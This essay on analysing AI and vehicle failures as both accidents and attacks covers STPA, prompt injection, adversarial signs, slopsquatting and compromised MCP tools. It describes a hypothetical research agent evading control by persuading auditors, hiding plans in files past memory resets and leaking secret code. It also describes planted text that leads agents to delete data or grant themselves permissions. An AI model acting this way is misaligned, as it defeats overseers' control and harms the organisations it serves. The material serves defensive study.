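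Improving the approval step would help too. If the approval request showed the database's name and the number of current orders in the table, both read directly from the database, an attentive administrator could stop the deletion in every scenario. But the company shouldn't rely on approval alone, because Microsoft's red team got past human approval by wearing people down.

### An AI company's research agent

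In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent writes code, runs experiments and can browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius looked for ways the agent could send the company's secret code to outsiders. The setup comes from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* by Korbak and colleagues (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

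The company in this setup has several safeguards. A weaker AI model that it trusts checks the agent's work, as does a second copy of the agent, and a human auditor examines suspicious results. Mylius treated the whole company as the system, which brought its managers and their priorities into the analysis. From a list of 18 hazards he concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data outside, and worked through four entries in his table of unsafe control actions:

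- The team that runs the safeguards shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft. The company wants its research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The company's software tells the agent to clear its memory between tasks, but a bug prevents this and nothing checks the result.
- The auditor approves malicious work because the agent has been able to persuade them that it is harmless.
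- The agent stores information in ordinary files, which lets it carry plans past the memory reset.

Only the bug resembles an ordinary accident. The late shutdown, like the engineer's decision to skip a check, is deliberate but not malicious. The persuasion and the hidden notes come from the agent itself. Mylius avoids the word "accident" in his glossary because he also wants to cover deliberate misuse.

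Mylius reports that STPA revealed causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, particularly in how people and organisations behave. He says the safety case would be stronger if it addressed them. The evidence for STPA's advantage is limited because Korbak and colleagues didn't intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't compare the two analyses item by item. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. His results are reasonable grounds for the trial he recommends, in which a developer would apply STPA to a real system and record the cost and any new hazards.

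### False data in medical devices

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that automates part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. The tool looks for false data injection, in which an attacker feeds false readings to a model through connected equipment. For example, an attacker could alter the readings that a glucose meter sends to an app, and the app would then recommend the wrong dose of insulin. This risk is hard to see at the design stage because different companies may make the app and the meter, and a patient may connect the two at home.

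An analyst gives SAMD the device's control structure and documents. The tool identifies the technologies the documents mention, searches a public database for recent vulnerabilities in each, and uses a language model to select those that could let an attacker alter the data. A language model then writes an attack scenario for each one, from gathering information to the effect on the patient.

Hallajiyan and colleagues tested SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. SAMD found all 30 technologies in the public documents, although manufacturers keep many technical details confidential. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as relevant. People confirmed 36 of those, a precision of 63.2%. They also checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities SAMD had rejected and found none relevant.

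The reported 95.3% accuracy of the attack scenarios is the average of five devices' scores. Four devices scored 100%, including one with a single scenario, while the device with 17 scenarios scored 76.5%. Across all 36 scenarios, 32 were correct, or 89%. Two other language models judged the scenarios, after people had removed the 21 irrelevant vulnerabilities. If people had not removed them, SAMD would have written 57 scenarios, and only about 56% would have been both relevant and correct.

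A manufacturer could still save time by reviewing 57 candidates instead of searching for them, and the analysis took just over three minutes for the slowest device. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review. The manufacturer would also need to analyze accidents separately, because SAMD covers only attacks. A faulty glucose meter could lead to the same wrong dose without an attacker, and a limit on how much insulin the pump delivers would protect the patient in both cases.

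### Choosing without probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities, so the company can't use it to decide which constraint to pay for first. Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the detailed design exists, and perhaps not even then if the system depends heavily on software. They say that engineers on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards that had plausible causes as extremely unlikely. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available guide when the possible harm is severe and data are scarce.

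These are good reasons not to discard a scenario because it seems improbable, but they don't help much in choosing which scenarios to address on a limited budget. The analyst can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss each one traces back to, but the three deletions would rank equally.

The company could use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to compare them. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting* (2017) similarly suggests that a model built with STPA-Sec can be a building block for quantitative analysis. The company's fault tree had branches for the agent's errors and for planted instructions, but none for an agent that knowingly ignores a limit. STPA would supply the missing branch, but someone would still have to estimate how often an agent does this.

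The work also takes time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an analysis. They found defects that Google, had it known about them earlier, could probably have fixed in time to prevent at least four major incidents. This estimate benefits from hindsight, but the effort seems modest for a system that could do serious damage.

### What the diagram leaves out

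An analyst who forgot to include web pages in the agent's control structure might never ask who could write on them. Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes in the diagram usually matter little, because an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will still examine it along with the other feedback. Mylius's analysis supports this. He found the problem of a memory reset that doesn't work, even though he listed it as an unsafe control action and the handbook's definitions make it a safe command that goes wrong after it is issued.

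The reply is less convincing when the diagram leaves something out. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios so that reviewers can check them for gaps. This should help reviewers notice an unexplored connection in the diagram, but they would still need to know the system well to notice that the diagram is missing one.

Language models could take over some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the language model also draws the control structure, so the slots can't reveal a controller the model left out.

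Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool and found that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis. An engineer who pasted in an outdated description could skew the analysis in the same way by accident.

### Whether one question about attackers is enough

Security specialists may find a single added question about adversaries inadequate. It doesn't require the analyst to consider what an attacker wants, what resources each route takes or how the attacker will respond to a new defence. An analyst who knows little about prompt injection could answer it without thinking of a web page planted by an attacker. Hallajiyan and colleagues address part of this problem by searching a vulnerability database, but that search would probably miss the planted page too.

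STPA-Sec may also miss attacks that don't affect safety, according to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, which adapts the method to follow data through a system. Leveson and Thomas allow "loss of sensitive information" as a loss, so an analyst can include theft from the start. But a stranger might read the orders passing between two services without causing an unsafe command, and an analyst who follows the data is more likely to notice this.

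A constraint on the system can work without detailed knowledge of the attacker. If the database rejects a command to delete orders, it doesn't matter how an attacker worded the planted page that prompted it. But the constraint works only while it stays in place, and an attacker blocked by it has a reason to remove it. Suppose the agent can edit the script that sets database permissions. A planted page could tell the agent to give its own login permission to delete orders, and then to delete them. The analyst should therefore add "change permissions" to the list of commands and apply the third and fourth steps to it too.

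## When one weakness causes accidents and admits attackers

The agent's login can delete live tables whether a wrong address or a planted web page leads to the command. "Accident" and "attack" describe the trigger, but the weakness may be the same in both cases. Repairing the weakness after an accident may also stop an attack that nobody has tried yet. The company still has to measure the two risks differently, and a weakness that looks minor by one measure can look serious by the other.

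### Average risk and worst-case risk

Accident risk is an average over ordinary inputs, while attack risk is the worst result from any input an attacker can present. If a program fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times a day, it will have about one accident a day, but an attacker who can present a failing input will make it fail every time.

Suppose the engineers then fix most of the failing inputs, so that only one use in ten million fails. Accidents drop to one every ten days. The attacker may have to look for a new input, but once found, it will work as reliably as the old one did. The fix reduces accident risk because failing inputs turn up less often, but the risk of attack remains as long as the attacker can reach any of them.

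Rarity gives limited protection against an attacker who searches for failures. If a failure occurs once in a million ordinary uses, an attacker trying ordinary inputs at random would need about a million attempts on average to trigger it. At 100 attempts a second, this would take less than three hours. The company could slow the search by limiting how many requests each user can make, but this would not reduce accidents.

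A high accident risk doesn't always mean a high attack risk. A program that fails whenever a sensor overheats may fail every week in summer, but an attacker who can't get near the sensor can't exploit that weakness.

### A worn sign and a sign with stickers

Suppose a driverless car approaches a stop sign with faded paint, and its image classifier labels the sign as a speed limit sign. At the next junction, somebody has put stickers on a clean stop sign to make cars misclassify it, and the classifier makes the same mistake. The first failure is accidental and the second is adversarial, though the camera and computer worked normally both times.

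Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such errors are closely related. They treated all the images that a classifier gets wrong as a single "error set" and measured it in two ways. Corruption robustness is the probability that an image with random noise added falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image has no error within a certain distance, measured by how much the pixel values would have to change.

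The two measures are tied together exactly in a linear classifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary. The distance *d* from a clean image to the nearest error is:

*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate in noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and −Φ⁻¹(μ) converts the error rate into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong, the nearest error is about 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away from the original image. The small images in this example consist of 3,072 numbers, and noise changes all of them, so a typical noisy image is about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. That is about 24 times as far as the nearest error. Random noise spreads its changes over thousands of directions, most of which hardly affect the answer, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the nearest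 error.

The formula also shows that a better accident record may do little to stop attackers. If developers cut the error rate in noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.48. An attacker would need to change the image about twice as much, which is still less than a tenth of the change that typical noise makes.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula described them fairly well. They searched for the errors nearest to clean images in several image classifiers, and most distances were close to the predicted ones. For one photograph, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 and the search found one at 0.189. For another, the formula predicted 0.081 and the search found one at 0.159. They concluded that explaining why adversarial examples exist requires no special theory,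 because a classifier that makes some errors in noise will usually also have errors close to clean images.

Natural adversarial examples are ordinary photographs that can mislead a classifier as an attack would. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) published a set of unaltered images on which one well-known network was right only about 2% of the time. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the researchers ran a different network on photographs that users had uploaded, and discarded those it classified correctly or got wrong with low confidence. Because the remaining 7,500 images came from a search for failures, the 2% is not an accident rate. It is closer to a worst-case figure, with the search limited to existing photographs.

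The images also misled networks that were not used to choose them, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to shared weaknesses. An attacker could therefore find a photograph that fools their own classifier and use it against someone else's.

Later work showed that accidental and adversarial errors can still look quite different. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task with almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors occurred mostly on images near the true boundary between two categories, where people also have difficulty. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to realistic images reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and most of the remaining errors resembled ordinary errors on hard cases.

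This suggests that testing with faded stop signs should help against an attacker who can only make a sign look worn. It may help much less against stickers in a computer-generated pattern, because a person would still recognise the sign at once and no ordinary road test would include that pattern.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked the perception of a widely used driver assistance system and simulated how drivers and automatic safety functions might intervene. Timely intervention by either was important for preventing accidents. A driver who brakes in time can prevent a crash without knowing whether the car misread a worn sign or an altered one. But the interventions could conflict with one another, so a manufacturer can't simply add up the benefits of each safety function.

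### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models have a different weakness that also causes accidents and admits attackers. In a database, programmers can use "parameterised" queries to keep commands separate from the text that users type in, so the database never runs that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security specialists not to expect a similar remedy for AI models. It explains that a language model only ever predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from the text so far.

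*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the problem in a formula. A developer writes a prompt *p*, such as a request to fix the problems in a bug report. The program attaches the bug report *d* to the end of the prompt, and the model *F* receives both as one string:

*F*(*p* ‖ *d*)

Nothing in this string forces the model to treat *p* as a command and *d* only as information. Developers can put labels around the bug report, and David C accepts that this makes attacks harder. But labels and warnings "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026), because the model processes them as text too.

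The missing boundary also causes accidents. Suppose one of the company's engineers ends a bug report with the line "Fix: drop the orders table and reload it". She is only recording what worked on her own test copy, but the coding agent reads the report while connected to the live database and follows the line as an instruction. If a stranger had written the same line to destroy data, it would have been prompt injection.

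*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models resist this kind of harmless text. Each test gives the model one task, such as translating or reformatting a document. The document contains three stray remarks of the kind people leave in drafts and emails, such as "Output as JSON". To pass, a model must do the task, ignore all three remarks and keep the right format.

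Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen3 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest, even though the small model is weaker at most language tasks and a poor translation also counts as a fail. Su and colleagues think that larger models overinterpret the document and treat incidental remarks as requests. Reasoning before the answer made small and medium-sized models worse but helped "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the network works on each token.

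The leading commercial models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall, though none was fully robust. These models are no longer the newest, and the mistakes in the test were wrong formats and missing passages rather than lost data. Still, harmless text also misleads agents that can do damage. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* and found that harmless text contributed to 21 harmful sessions, compared with 13 for attackers' text.

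Su and colleagues improved the pass rate by up to 15.5% with further training that rewarded models for ignoring the stray remarks. Such training may not help against attackers, even though both problems involve text that the model should only read, because an attacker, unlike the test, can keep rewriting the text until it works.

### More authority than the task needs

Excess authority increases the damage when an agent misreads a sign or obeys instructions in a bug report, though it doesn't cause either failure. To estimate the damage from an attack, David C suggests assuming the worst that somebody could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Damage from accidents should instead be averaged over the mistakes that the agent is likely to make.

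Suppose the agent's login can delete any of 50 live tables. Losing the orders table would cost the company $1,000,000, and losing any of the other 49 would cost $1,000. If a mistaken deletion is equally likely to hit each table, it costs $20,980 on average. An attacker who can cause one deletion will choose the orders table, and the company will lose $1,000,000. The next table shows two ways to reduce the agent's permissions, assuming that a command to delete a protected table fails.

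| Permissions | Average cost of a mistaken deletion | Cost of the worst single deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tables | $20,980 | $1,000,000 |
| The orders and nine others | $20,180 | $1,000,000 |
| Every table except the orders | $980 | $1,000 |

Protecting the orders alone cuts the average cost of an accident by 95% and the worst deletion by 99.9%, while protecting 40 minor tables achieves very little. The company should therefore judge permissions by what they give access to rather than by how many there are.

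Real incidents suggest that authority is a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues collected 72 agent incidents with real-world harm. In 21 of them, the main cause was "unchecked authority", meaning that an agent could take a serious action that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. In 23 others, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. Restricting permissions would not stop an agent from confusing two targets, but it could reduce the harm that results.

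Wang and colleagues then ran five AI models through simulated versions of these and other incidents. The models caused harm in 29% to 44% of sessions involving unchecked authority, and in 0% to 28% of sessions involving untrusted instructions. The scenarios differed in many ways besides permissions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of authority alone. The results do show that a model can resist planted text and still publish or delete something it shouldn't.

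David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that would lower a model's privileges to a person's level whenever it processes information from that person. An agent that reads a stranger's web page would lose its right to delete tables, because the stranger has no such right. The rule would also help prevent accidents caused by harmless text from strangers. It would not help with the engineer's bug report if she is allowed to delete live tables herself, because the agent would keep that right while reading it.

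### Three standards for one car

Car makers have separate standards for accidents, attacks, and failures in which nothing has broken. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, the standard assumes that a system is acceptably safe as long as it works normally. This assumption became doubtful once cars began to rely on sensors for information about their surroundings, because a sensor system can cause a hazard without malfunctioning.

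ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills this gap by covering unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", where engineers have specified a function inadequately or it doesn't perform well enough. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

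The third standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road Vehicles*, 2021), covers attacks. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, from concept until the vehicle is scrapped.

| Standard | What it covers | How the car could miss a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | The camera's processor fails |
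| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a malfunction | The classifier misreads a faded sign |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity threats | Somebody breaks into the car's network and replaces the camera's images |

The sign with stickers is harder to classify. Nothing in the car malfunctioned, so the failure falls outside ISO 26262. The classifier performed badly, as it did with the faded sign, but somebody altered this sign on purpose, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 is the most natural fit for an attack, but the attacker never touched the vehicle's electronics. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), that standard does not cover equipment outside the vehicle, such as roadside communication units. It presumably does not cover a painted metal sign either, although it does cover the camera that reads the sign.

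Researchers have disagreed about how to classify such attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) acknowledges that they are usually classed as cybersecurity problems, but argues for including them in ISO 21448 work because malicious signs are part of the driving environment. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) had already used the ISO 21448 process to identify which parts of a system fail when an attacker compromises a sensor.

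The altered sign seems to need both analyses. A security team should consider who might alter signs and how, and a safety team should treat the misreading as one more limit of the classifier. But each team may assume the other has dealt with the problem. The safety team may set the sign aside because somebody altered it deliberately, while the security team looks for ways into the car's network, which an attacker doesn't need in order to alter a sign.

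A safety team that includes the altered sign in its analysis may still underestimate the risk. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how engineers using the earlier version of ISO 21448 reduce unsafe situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. The current edition also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. If a pattern of stickers appears by chance on one sign in ten million, it adds almost nothing to the average risk. That estimate no longer holds once someone publishes the pattern and others print it.

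The teams can also fail to share useful evidence. The security team could use the safety team's list of signs that the classifier misreads to anticipate what an attacker might try. From successful attacks, the safety team could learn which combinations of dirt, stickers and shade to look for on real roads.

ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) repeats an earlier judgement that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 sufficiently covers AI in vehicles. The newer ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals specifically with AI and road vehicle safety.

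### One analysis or two

The altered sign is a good reason to analyse accidents and attacks together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also supports this, calling a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. The supposed separation of safety systems often does not exist, though engineers sometimes assume that special hardware or the lack of an outside connection makes these systems immune to attack.

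Analysing accidents and attacks together also helps engineers find fixes that address both. Ford and colleagues recommended that developers of defences against adversarial examples also test them on ordinary image corruption, since a real improvement in robustness to one should usually bring some improvement in robustness to the other. For AI agents, *Sapien* (2026) calls both actions caused by planted text and actions that arise without an adversary "rogue actions", and proposes a policy engine that would check an agent's actions for either kind.

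The case for analysing accidents and attacks separately is that only attackers react to defences. In a joint analysis, it is easy to treat the attacker as one more cause on a list and forget that they may change their route when the company blocks it. A specialist review can also go into much more detail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) looked only at malicious attacks on AI agents and excluded ordinary model errors. They identified 284 attacks from 98 sources and recorded where the attacker inserts something in each one and what activates it later.

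This distinction matters for agents with memory. An attacker might plant a false note in an agent's memory in March, and it might have no effect until somebody asks about refunds in June. An analyst who looks only at the June session could easily mistake the agent's odd decision for an ordinary error. Truong-Le and colleagues also found that researchers had directly tested only 278 of 660 claimed links between a safeguard and an attack, or 42%. A joint review might well have missed this gap, because a safeguard with a good record against accidents could seem proven against attacks too.

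Specialisation also leaves gaps. A review that covers only attacks would omit the bug report that the agent mistook for an instruction, because its author meant no harm. A company that builds its defences from such a review might buy a detector for malicious text, which would not be designed to flag her report.

Separate measurements are useful even when the weakness is shared, because a combined "robustness" score would hide differences like the one Ford and colleagues found. They compared classifiers that they had trained on noisy images with one that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. On average, both kinds of training improved performance on noisy images and increased the distance to the nearest error, but training on noise helped more against noise, and training on adversarial examples increased the distance more.

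It therefore seems best to keep one list of weaknesses and assess each one twice, once for accidents and once for attacks. For the stop sign, the car maker would estimate how often cars meet signs that the classifier misreads, and would separately hire people to try to fool the classifier by altering signs in any way they can. If a new classifier improves only the first result, the car maker can fairly claim fewer accidents but not better protection against attackers. The teams doing the two assessments should see both results, since either may know of a repair the other hasn't considered.

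### Acting on the trigger or on the weakness

When choosing between repairs, it helps to ask whether each one removes a trigger or the weakness that the trigger uses.

| Defence | Acts on | Against accidents | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace faded signs | Trigger | Helps | No effect on stickers |
| Correct the database address | Trigger | Prevents that mistake | No effect on planted text |
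| Block text with known attack wording | Trigger | Rarely helps | Helps until the attacker rewords the text |
| Train the classifier on worn and altered signs | Weakness | Helps | Helps in part |
| Stop outside text from authorising actions | Weakness | Helps if the rule covers harmless text | Helps regardless of wording |
| Remove the right to delete live orders | Weakness | Helps | Helps regardless of wording |

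Defences that act on a trigger are often cheap and quick to put in place, and the company should certainly correct a wrong address. But these defences usually help with only one kind of failure. David C is wary of filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

Wang and colleagues tested something similar. They ran agents with several kinds of defence, then changed some of the scenarios to get around the defences. With checks on the agents' tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending limits, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (about 4%). In the scenarios designed to evade these checks, they caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions (about 28%). The evasions worked where a check matched only the form of an action. For example, a rule against fetching data from listed addresses failed when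 the data was at an unlisted address.

Tracking where data came from held up better. The models caused no harm in the 141 sessions with this defence, but they did in 3 of the 62 sessions designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues wrote evasions for only some of the defended scenarios, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The poor result for tool checks shouldn't count against restricted logins, which are included in that category but act on a weakness.

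A defence that resembles a trigger filter can still remove a weakness if it checks the right thing. In one of the simulated incidents, a tool changed its description after a user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which changes with any edit to the text. The fingerprint would also catch a careless update by an honest developer, because the check doesn't depend on why the description changed.

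Removing a weakness often makes a system less useful. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the models caused harm, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Wang and colleagues didn't test confirmation against an attacker who tries to get around it. A company may reasonably accept the delay from confirmation when an agent deletes data from a live database, but not for every file the agent edits.

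Filters are also useful as alarms. David C recommends recording failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack. A command may keep failing in the same way because of an engineer's mistake, such as a wrong address in a file. If the failed commands change slightly each time and come closer to working, the company should suspect that someone is searching for a way in.

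## Failures that travel through a network

Failures in connected systems can start further away and take longer to cause harm than those in the examples so far, where a table was gone minutes after the agent read or misread something. The company's agent installs software that strangers wrote, relies on tools that their makers update, and may take advice from other agents. The trigger can therefore appear in someone else's files months before the harm. One bad file can also reach thousands of agents at once. A single incident can involve both an accident and an attack, because a stranger can exploit someone else's honest mistake.

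### Labelling each link

Two careful investigators may disagree about whether an incident that spread through a network was an accident or an attack, because one looks at how it began and the other at how it ended. It helps to first work backwards from the harm, recording each event that made the next one possible. Investigators can then identify the trigger and weakness for each link in this chain and label the link adversarial, accidental or, if the evidence doesn't show which, unknown.

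The investigator should also ask whether the harm would have happened without each link, since a malicious act can be part of an incident but make little difference to the outcome.

After this, the company may not need a label for the whole chain, because the links already show whether an attacker was involved and what needs repair. If a form allows only one label, the company could reasonably choose "attack" whenever the harm depended on an adversarial link, and describe the accidental links in the notes.

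In their review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le and colleagues instead give each attack one main class based on its decisive mechanism, even if it passes through several stages. This works well for a catalogue of attacks, but the review leaves out ordinary model errors, so it would omit the first step of a chain that begins with a model's mistake.

### A package that does not exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models that write code often include the command to install a package, and sometimes no package of that name exists. Normally the command then fails harmlessly. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish harmful code under it and wait for a model to suggest it again. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

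Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes the attack in six stages. For the company's coding agent, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Trigger | Weakness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger collects package names that models invent | The stranger's coding questions | Models produce plausible names without checking them | Adversarial |
| The stranger publishes harmful code under one of the names | The stranger's upload | Neither registry reviews first-time uploads | Adversarial |
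| The agent's model invents the same name | An engineer's request for code | Models produce plausible names without checking them | Accidental |
| The agent installs the package | The install command the model wrote | The agent can install any public package without approval | Accidental |
| The package sends the live database's password to the stranger | The stranger's code | The agent's session holds the password | Adversarial |

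The model makes the same mistake twice in this chain. The stranger hoped for the first mistake, but nobody wanted the second, which happened when the engineer asked for code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!* that checking whether a package exists before installing it doesn't work once an attacker has registered the name. The check therefore catches the mistake only while it is harmless. Limiting the agent to packages that an engineer has approved would prevent the installation whether or not anyone had registered the name. Keeping the live password out of the session would limit the damage if the agent installed the package anyway.

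### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models coding tasks in Python and JavaScript. Some tasks were real questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the output and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then compared the names with lists of every package in the Python and JavaScript registries.

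Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so most of the names must have come from the follow-up questions. The percentages are therefore a better measure of what models recommend when asked than of what an agent would install on its own.

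An invented name is much more useful to an attacker if the model produces it repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name appeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never appeared again in 39%. A simple error rate does not reflect this difference because it counts every invented name equally.

In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same kinds of questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, without asking follow-up questions. The five models had 104 invented names in common. If a registry allowed an attacker to register one of these names, the attacker could reach users of several companies' models.

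Even the claim that a model invented a name needs checking. An earlier version of Churilov's study listed 127 shared names, but some came from correct code that imported Python modules whose names differ from their packages' names.

### What has happened to the invented names

Few of the invented names have been registered so far. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282, about 1%, had become real packages within roughly six months. One carried malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so those registrations should be classified as "unknown". Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them.

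Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for six months, which created an accidental experiment because attackers could have used it as a list of targets. People registered published names no more often than unpublished ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was small and could only have detected a large increase. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries had removed.

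Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, describes how the name of a nonexistent package spread through copied instructions. In October 2025, somebody published 47 AI-written "skills", which are files of instructions for agents. At least two included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist but whose name resembles those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files, apparently without checking them, until the name appeared in 237 code repositories. An attacker could have registered the name, but Eriksen, who works for a security company, registered it first, in January 2026, with a harmless package. After the first day, the package still received one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions. Download counts can't show whether an agent or a person ran the command,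 but somebody was clearly still using the files.

Everything in this chain was accidental until Eriksen registered the name, which he did to protect people. If an attacker had registered it first, the skill files and the downloads would have been the same, but an investigator would have had to label the registration an attack.

People also spread package names that models invent. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes how a researcher uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli after models kept suggesting that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into its public instructions. Durnas also discusses unused-imports, which did contain malware. Its author may have chosen the name because models suggest it or because people confuse it with a real package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The upload was an attack in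 either case, but it is uncertain whether a model's mistake contributed to it.

Models invent names for skills, as they do for packages. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), models repeated some invented skill names in up to 7.8 of 10 runs. The researchers published a harmless skill under one such name and told an agent in an isolated test environment to install what it had recommended. The agent searched GitHub and installed the researchers' skill.

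### Tools that turn malicious after approval

An agent's tools can also become dangerous after a company has approved them. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One such tool, postmark-mcp, let agents send email. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), the tool's first 15 versions worked as promised, and it was downloaded over 1,500 times a week. The next version added one line of code that copied every email to the developer's server. The Stack reports that Postmark, the email company whose name the tool used, had nothing to do with it.

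A user who tested the tool thoroughly at the start would have found nothing wrong. The agent would not have noticed the theft either, because each email still went out successfully, as noted by Koi Security, which discovered the theft. The update was the adversarial trigger, and the weakness was that users had approved one version and then accepted whatever the developer published later.

A digital fingerprint of the tool's description might not have helped, because the new line was in the code. A company could instead approve one exact version, record a fingerprint of all its files, and refuse any other version until somebody has reviewed it. The agent then won't receive urgent security fixes automatically, so the reviewer has to work quickly.

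### Ten thousand copies

A shared component changes how many systems fail together, even if each one fails no more often than before. Imagine 10,000 copies of an agent, each of which fails independently once in 100,000 days on average. Together they have

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 failures a day,

or one every ten days. Two or more will fail on the same day about once every seven months. The chance of even ten failing on the same day is negligible.

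The copies might instead never fail on their own but all load the same component, a bad version of which arrives on average once in 100,000 days. Each copy still fails once in 100,000 days, and the average is still 0.1 failures a day, but now all 10,000 copies stop together about once every 274 years. Somebody who looked only at the failure rate of one copy could not tell the two situations apart. But a standby copy would be useless in the second, because it would load the same bad component.

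If thousands of copies fail within minutes, an investigator can rule out coincidence but can't conclude that someone attacked them, because a careless update can have the same effect.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that monitors Windows computers for intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike's *Root Cause Analysis*, published that August, traces the crashes to an ordinary bug. One part of the software expected 21 input values, but another supplied only 20. The mismatch had been harmless for months because earlier updates did not use the last value. The July update did, so the software tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

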